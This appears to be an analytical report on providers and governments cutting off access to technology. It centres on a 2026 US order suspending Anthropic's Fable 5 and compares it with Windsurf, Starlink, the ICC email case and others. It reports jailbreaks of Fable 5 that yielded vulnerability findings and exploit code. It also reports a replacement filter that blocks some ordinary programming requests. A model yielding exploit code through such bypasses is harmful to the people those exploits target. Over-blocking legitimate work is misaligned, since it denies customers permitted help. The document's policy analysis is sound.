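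Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) is the source for most of the June 12 times in the table. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) is the source for the letter's arrival, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) is the source for the later dates.

| Date (Eastern time) | Event |
|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic releases both models. |
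| June 12, early | Officials spend hours asking Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. |
| June 12, 1 pm | By Anthropic's account, the government gives it 90 minutes to take both models down. |
| June 12, 5:21 pm | The Commerce Department's letter arrives. |
| June 12, about 10 pm | Users lose access to Fable 5. |
| June 26 | The government lets selected US organisations use Mythos 5 again. |
| June 30 | The government lifts the controls. |
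| July 1 | Fable 5 returns worldwide. |

The letter came from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. According to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026), Anthropic needed a licence to give any foreign national access, anywhere in the world, and faced criminal and civil penalties if it did not comply. Steptoe, a law firm, explains that US law treats giving a controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. The order therefore covered some Anthropic employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it suspended both models for every customer. Its other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, remained available.

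The legal basis was uncertain. Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company that it needs a licence for a particular product. Harvard Law Review points out that US law hasn't settled whether a provider exports anything when someone abroad sends a prompt and receives a reply. Anthropic negotiated instead of asking a court to decide, and the law firm HSF Kramer (2026) suggests that other companies may also get faster results that way.

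### What each side said

The letter gave no reason for the restrictions. The government's reasons come mostly from officials who spoke to reporters and from David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump.

Researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic and one of its suppliers, had found a *jailbreak*, a way to get past a model's safeguards. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, personally warned Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and other officials. Digital Today reports that the National Security Agency reviewed Amazon's findings and the administration judged the evidence sufficient. According to Fortune (2026), Sacks wrote that the government then asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. Officials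 called the order a last resort.

Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and the danger small. The technique got Fable 5 to identify some software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. When Anthropic repeated this with other models, several less capable ones found the same flaws, and every model tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. Anthropic also objected that no company can make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, so the same standard would stop almost every new release. It agreed that the government should be able to block dangerous models, but wanted a legal process with clear rules.

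Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a lot of money at stake. But it published enough detail for others to check the comparison, while the government has published neither Amazon's report nor the NSA's review. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) reports that more than 100 cybersecurity leaders also argued in an open letter that Fable 5 was not uniquely dangerous. But a team at Britain's AI Security Institute reported that it had developed one jailbreak within hours and made "substantial progress" towards a universal one, which would unlock a wide range of harmful abilities. This was compatible with Anthropic's statement that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak, but the safeguards were under more pressure than the statement implied.

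Reporters and critics have suggested two other motives. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* connects the order to worries that a Chinese organisation had gained access to Mythos. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* notes that this account relies on anonymous sources.

The other suggestion is that the administration wanted to punish Anthropic. In February Trump had told federal agencies to stop using its models because the company would not let the Pentagon use them for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that some observers saw the June order as part of the same dispute. Sacks denied any connection. A formal review by other agencies would have left a record of the reasons for the decision, but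 the head of the Commerce Department's export control bureau later told Congress that there had been none and that the law did not require one (S&P Global, 2026).

### What customers did

Cosmic, a company that hosts website content and runs agents for its customers, moved every agent that used Fable 5 to Opus 4.8. *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back* (Spiro, 2026) describes the switch as automatic and without downtime. Spiro works for Cosmic, and the post advertises its product, so the account is better evidence of what the company did than of how well the agents worked afterward.

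Cosmic's system picks the best remaining model from the same provider. This worked in June because the order named only two models, but it would have failed if the government had restricted all of Anthropic's models or if Anthropic had closed Cosmic's account. When Fable 5 returned, Cosmic left the agents on Opus 4.8 until their owners chose to switch back, so some customers may have stayed on the older model long after the order ended.

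Kilo, which sells coding tools that work with hundreds of models, steered its users to other developers. Its post *You Don't Have to Use Fable and Mythos* recommended GPT-5.5 and three open-weight models, two of them Chinese. One of the Chinese models, MiniMax M3, became the third most popular model among Kilo's users on OpenRouter, a marketplace for models. But M3 was also new, and its developer had just made a 50% discount permanent, so the withdrawal may explain only part of its popularity.

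The substitutes were weaker. Kilo reports that Fable 5 scored 80.3% on SWE-bench Pro, a test of programming tasks, while M3 scored 59.0%, slightly above GPT-5.5. M3 cost about a fortieth as much as Fable 5. A customer with simple tasks might have saved money by switching, but one with difficult programming work had no equally capable replacement.

Legion LegalTech, a Californian company that makes software for lawyers, sued the US government on June 23. Some of its developers are Canadians working in Canada. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) quotes the complaint's description of the harm as "immediate, irreparable, and existential". A company seeking a court order has reason to describe its losses in the strongest terms, and Legion could still use Anthropic's older models. Its better argument was that rivals might gain an advantage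 during a long suspension.

The order also affected work unrelated to attacks. Britain's AI Security Institute lost access to the models it was testing for safety. Tom Tugendhat, a British member of parliament, complained that dozens of British hospitals and companies had lost access overnight.

These are a few public cases, and nobody has published a count of how many customers switched, waited or stopped work. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so few firms can have come to depend on it. The parcel company from the earlier example would have gone back to the model it used the week before. Losing a model it had relied on for two years would be much harder to cope with.

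Customers also had to make sure that their software complied with the order. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised them to look for tools that called Fable 5 indirectly, for instance through a setting that always selects the newest model, and to check whether an intermediary was still passing requests to it. The courier's agent was allowed to switch to Opus 4.8, but using a reseller that still offered Fable 5 would have circumvented the decision to withdraw it.

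### What Anthropic agreed to

The government restored access in stages. It first allowed more than 100 US companies and federal agencies to use Mythos 5, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (Axios, 2026) reports that the letter permitting this stated that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on releases of these models. Foreign partners, including allied governments, had to wait longer.

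Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. But the filter blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, so the model was slightly less useful to customers when it returned.

Anthropic also promised to give the government early access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, to report serious jailbreaks and misuse, and to set aside staff and computing power for joint research. Lutnick listed similar commitments when he lifted the controls. Anthropic says some of this continued earlier cooperation, which had included nearly two years of testing before release. The order therefore secured less than the full list suggests, although the company did describe parts of the list as new.

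### Early access and the limited release of GPT-5.6

Ten days before the order, Trump had signed an executive order on advanced AI. It set up a voluntary framework for developers to give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before release. Agencies had until August to work out the details.

On June 25, Axios reported that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked a company to restrict a model before its release. OpenAI agreed. It released the model to about 20 companies the next day, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

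Roytburg and Nolan (2026) report in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* that, as part of the approval process, OpenAI sent the government names of customers and the government gave feedback. In OpenAI's own tests, the model had not reached the level of hacking ability that the company classes as critical. OpenAI called its cooperation voluntary but said it did not want this kind of process to become the long-term default.

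Axios reported at the time that the Trump administration had approved a broad launch by OpenAI on July 8. Later that month, CNBC reported that the government was also choosing which organisations could use the newest models first, a decision Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reprints the CNBC story and includes a White House official's denial that the government approves releases by private companies.

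The White House framework for testing AI models remains secret. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that the White House had finished it in August but hadn't published it. In October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) found that outsiders still didn't know which models it covers or whether it stops companies from sharing models with other governments. In November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about it.

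### Is it licensing?

The executive order says that it does not authorise any mandatory licensing or approval of new models. Just Security adds that the order could not lawfully have done so, because a president can require permits only under a statute passed by Congress.

Critics from different political camps reply that the practice matters more than the text. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls the result involuntary licensing in practice. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the action against Anthropic was an implicit threat to every other developer. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* objects mainly to the lack of rules. Under a formal licensing system, the conditions are published and a refused applicant can usually appeal.

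The dispute is easy to settle for Anthropic, which needed a licence, in the ordinary legal sense, to let foreigners use two of its models between June 12 and June 30. OpenAI's case is less clear, because no law required it to limit GPT-5.6. But OpenAI had just seen what happened to a competitor that refused a request to withdraw a model, and complying with a request is hardly voluntary if refusing is likely to bring a legal order within hours.

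Two cases are too few to establish that refusal always has this result. The government may have seen Fable 5 as an emergency and GPT-5.6 as a routine check. Publishing the framework would help settle the question, especially if it covered what happens to a company that declines to take part.

The Atlantic Council's analysis proposes limits that would apply whatever the system is called. Before suspending a model already in public use, the government would have to make a written finding of broad and continuing harm and send it to Congress within 48 hours. The order would expire after 30 days unless new evidence justified renewing it. Fable 5 was unavailable for 19 days, so the 30-day limit would not have restored it sooner, but the written finding would have given Anthropic a specific claim to contest.

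### Anthropic and Windsurf

Model providers also cut off customers without an order from any state. Windsurf, which made a programming tool, relied heavily on Anthropic's models. In June 2025 its chief executive, Varun Mohan, wrote on X that Anthropic had given it less than five days' notice before ending nearly all of its direct access to the Claude 3 models. Mohan said Windsurf had wanted to pay for the full capacity.

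Anthropic cut Windsurf's supply of Claude after news outlets reported that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf for around $3 billion. Both Anthropic and Windsurf acknowledged the cut. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave the expected sale as one reason, telling a TechCrunch conference that it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". He also said that Anthropic was short of computing power and wanted to reserve it for lasting partners.

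Windsurf bought some capacity from other companies that sold access to Claude, and offered its users a discount on Google's Gemini. Users with their own Anthropic accounts could connect them to the tool. These measures kept the product running, but users on the free plan lost Claude.

In July OpenAI's purchase fell through, and another start-up, Cognition, bought Windsurf and announced that the tool again had full access to the latest Claude models. The timing suggests that competition was the main reason for the withdrawal. The shortage of computing power might have eased in those six weeks, but it seems unlikely that this happened just as the link to OpenAI disappeared.

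### Anthropic and Chinese-owned companies

In September 2025 Anthropic changed its terms to exclude companies that are more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in places where Anthropic doesn't sell its products, such as China. It had already barred customers in China, and the new rule also covered, for example, a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore.

Anthropic argued that Chinese law could force such companies to share data or help the intelligence services. It also said they could use its models to build military applications or train competing models on Claude's answers. An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that the change would cost the company revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars.

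The affected companies made few public complaints. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, removed Claude from the international version of its programming tool Trae in November 2025, citing Anthropic's regional restrictions. This was two months after the announcement, so Trae's customers kept access to Claude for some time. Zhipu, a Chinese developer, quickly offered Claude's customers a package for moving to its own model.

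The lost revenue makes the security argument more believable, since a company seldom gives up so much money for appearances. But the rule also protects Anthropic from competitors who might learn from its models. Because the rule is based on ownership rather than conduct, a Chinese-owned delivery firm in Singapore can't regain access by behaving well.

### Email at the International Criminal Court

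In February 2025 Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague, over the court's investigations of Israel and the United States. US companies face penalties if they provide services to a person under such sanctions. In May the Associated Press, citing court staff, reported that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email account and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service.

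Microsoft confirms only part of this. It said it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the "disconnection" of the official, but had never stopped providing services to the court. Its president, Brad Smith, repeated that denial in June. In both versions, Khan lost the account and the court as a whole kept its email. Neither version establishes who decided to disable the account or who did it, since the court's own administrators could also have disabled it to protect everyone else's.

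Microsoft later told the New York Times that it had changed its policies to protect customers in such situations, and that four judges whom the US sanctioned in June 2025 had kept their email. The law had not changed, so Microsoft probably had some choice in Khan's case. Its lawyers might also have concluded that the risk was smaller than they had feared.

The incident had effects beyond the loss of one account. In October 2025 the German newspaper Handelsblatt reported that the court would replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, a German open-source product. European politicians have since regularly cited the case in debates about digital sovereignty, often saying incorrectly that Microsoft cut off the whole court.

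### Starlink in Ukraine

Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, has connected much of Ukraine's army since the first days of Russia's invasion in February 2022. Soldiers use it to send video from drones, direct artillery and steer unmanned boats. In April 2025 Ukraine had about 50,000 Starlink terminals and fewer than a thousand from Eutelsat, the main European alternative.

Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, and his biographer Walter Isaacson agree that Musk declined to extend Starlink coverage near Crimea in 2022. Isaacson's *Elon Musk* (2023) had originally given the now-famous account that Musk had the service switched off as Ukrainian sea drones approached the Russian fleet. Isaacson corrected it after Musk replied that coverage there had never been on, and that he had refused a Ukrainian request to activate it because SpaceX would have been "explicitly complicit in a major act of war".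 The refusal had the same effect on the drones as a cut-off.

In a disputed report from July 2025, Reuters wrote that Musk had ordered a shutdown of Starlink service in parts of southern Ukraine in late September 2022, during a Ukrainian counteroffensive. It cited three people familiar with the order, who said that at least a hundred terminals lost service. A Ukrainian official told Reuters that troops lost contact and that an attempt to encircle Russian forces failed as a result. SpaceX called the report inaccurate without specifying which parts. There is no public log of the network that could settle the dispute.

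A smaller interruption came in late October 2022, when CNN reported that about 1,300 terminals in Ukraine had gone offline because nobody had paid their monthly fees. SpaceX had told the Pentagon in September that it could not keep paying for the service there, but Musk had publicly withdrawn its demand for funding after an outcry. The Pentagon signed a contract with SpaceX in 2023.

In February 2025 Reuters reported that US negotiators had raised the possibility of cutting off Ukraine's access to Starlink while pressing the country for a minerals deal. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX runs Starlink, called the report false. A month later he wrote that Starlink would never turn off its terminals, however much he disagreed with Ukraine's policy. His promise doesn't bind the US government, which could order SpaceX to end the service.

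SpaceX has also withdrawn Starlink service at Ukraine's request. Russian troops had obtained terminals unofficially, and some were fitting them to attack drones. In February 2026 SpaceX and Ukraine's defence ministry introduced a list of approved terminals, and those not on the list stopped working in Ukraine. Some Ukrainian units that had not registered their terminals in time also lost their connection. In June 2026 Anthropic had no list of its users' nationalities, so a restriction on foreigners led to a shutdown for all users.

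### China's draft export controls

China is preparing a legal basis for its own withdrawals. On October 16, 2026, its commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the ministry expects most AI technology to remain freely exportable and that one aim of the controls is to prevent misuse.

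The draft covers deploying restricted models abroad, but exempts access through websites, apps and APIs, as well as technology already made public through open-source releases or research papers. Exports of new open-source technology would go through a simplified licensing procedure.

The American order restricted the kind of access that China's draft would leave unrestricted. The draft would not affect the courier if it used a Chinese model through the developer's API. But a European cloud company might need a licence to run a restricted Chinese model on its own computers, and customers would then remain dependent on servers in China.

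The exemption for published models protects copies that companies have already downloaded. Two of the four substitutes that Kilo recommended in June were Chinese open-weight models, so licensing could affect such backups if it delayed later versions. The draft's effect will depend on the final list and how readily the ministry grants licences. In the meantime, exporters must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

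### Comparing the motives

The table includes the limited release of GPT-5.6 and two reported events that SpaceX or Musk disputes.

| Case | Controller | Notice | Scope | Stated reason | Duration | Substitute | Concession sought or won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 2026 | US government, through Anthropic | Hours | Two models, all users | National security | 19 days for Fable 5 | Older Claude models, GPT-5.5 | New filter, early access, reports of misuse |
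| GPT-5.6, 2026 | US government, through OpenAI | Request before launch | All but about 20 companies | Security | About 12 days | GPT-5.5 | Staged release |
| Windsurf, 2025 | Anthropic | Under five days | Most direct access | Scarce computing, expected sale to OpenAI | About six weeks | Gemini, resellers of Claude | None known |
| Chinese-owned companies, 2025 | Anthropic | None in the announcement | Majority-owned companies worldwide | Security, law | No end date | Chinese and open-weight models | None known |
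| Court prosecutor's email, 2025 | US government and Microsoft; exact roles disputed | Not disclosed | One official | Sanctions | No return reported | Proton Mail | An end to certain investigations |
| Starlink shutdown, 2022 (disputed) | SpaceX | None reported | At least 100 terminals | None given | Not disclosed | Very little | None known |
| Starlink threat, 2025 (disputed) | US government, through SpaceX | Not applicable | Ukraine | None given | Never carried out | Very little | Minerals deal |
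| China's draft, 2026 | Chinese government | Published as a draft | 23 technologies | Preventing misuse | Not yet in force | API access, published models | None known |

The stated reason for a withdrawal is often the least informative part of a case report, because a controller can cite security for almost anything. The event that ends the withdrawal is usually better evidence of the motive. A controller acting for safety should restore the service when someone fixes the danger, and one that is bargaining should restore it when the other side makes a concession. A company that is only obeying the law should restore the service when the law allows it, and one that wants to hurt a competitor should restore it when the customer no longer has ties to that competitor.

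By this test, competition best explains the Windsurf case. Legal compliance explains part of the court case, although the sanctions Microsoft had to obey were a form of pressure on the court. The company's motive can differ from the government's, and the customer may hear only about the company's.

The test gives a mixed result for Fable 5. The government lifted its order after Anthropic had built a filter against the reported jailbreak, which fits a concern about safety. But the two sides agreed on the filter and the wider commitments together, so nobody outside the talks can tell whether the filter alone would have been enough. The order's scope also fits the stated danger poorly, because it targeted only foreigners and an American criminal could have used the same jailbreak. Export law may have been the only fast tool the government had, in which case the poor fit is weak evidence of its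 motives.

The limited release of GPT-5.6 shows how one withdrawal can make the next one unnecessary. The government obtained it with a request, two weeks after using a legal order against OpenAI's closest competitor. Even if the government intended that order purely as a safety measure, it gained leverage from it.

The evidence for open bargaining is weakest in the Ukrainian case, where the stakes were highest. Ukraine signed a minerals agreement with the United States on April 30, 2025, about ten weeks after US negotiators reportedly threatened to cut off its access to Starlink. But the United States had also suspended military aid and intelligence sharing for about a week in March, so even if the threat was made, it is unclear how much it contributed to the agreement.
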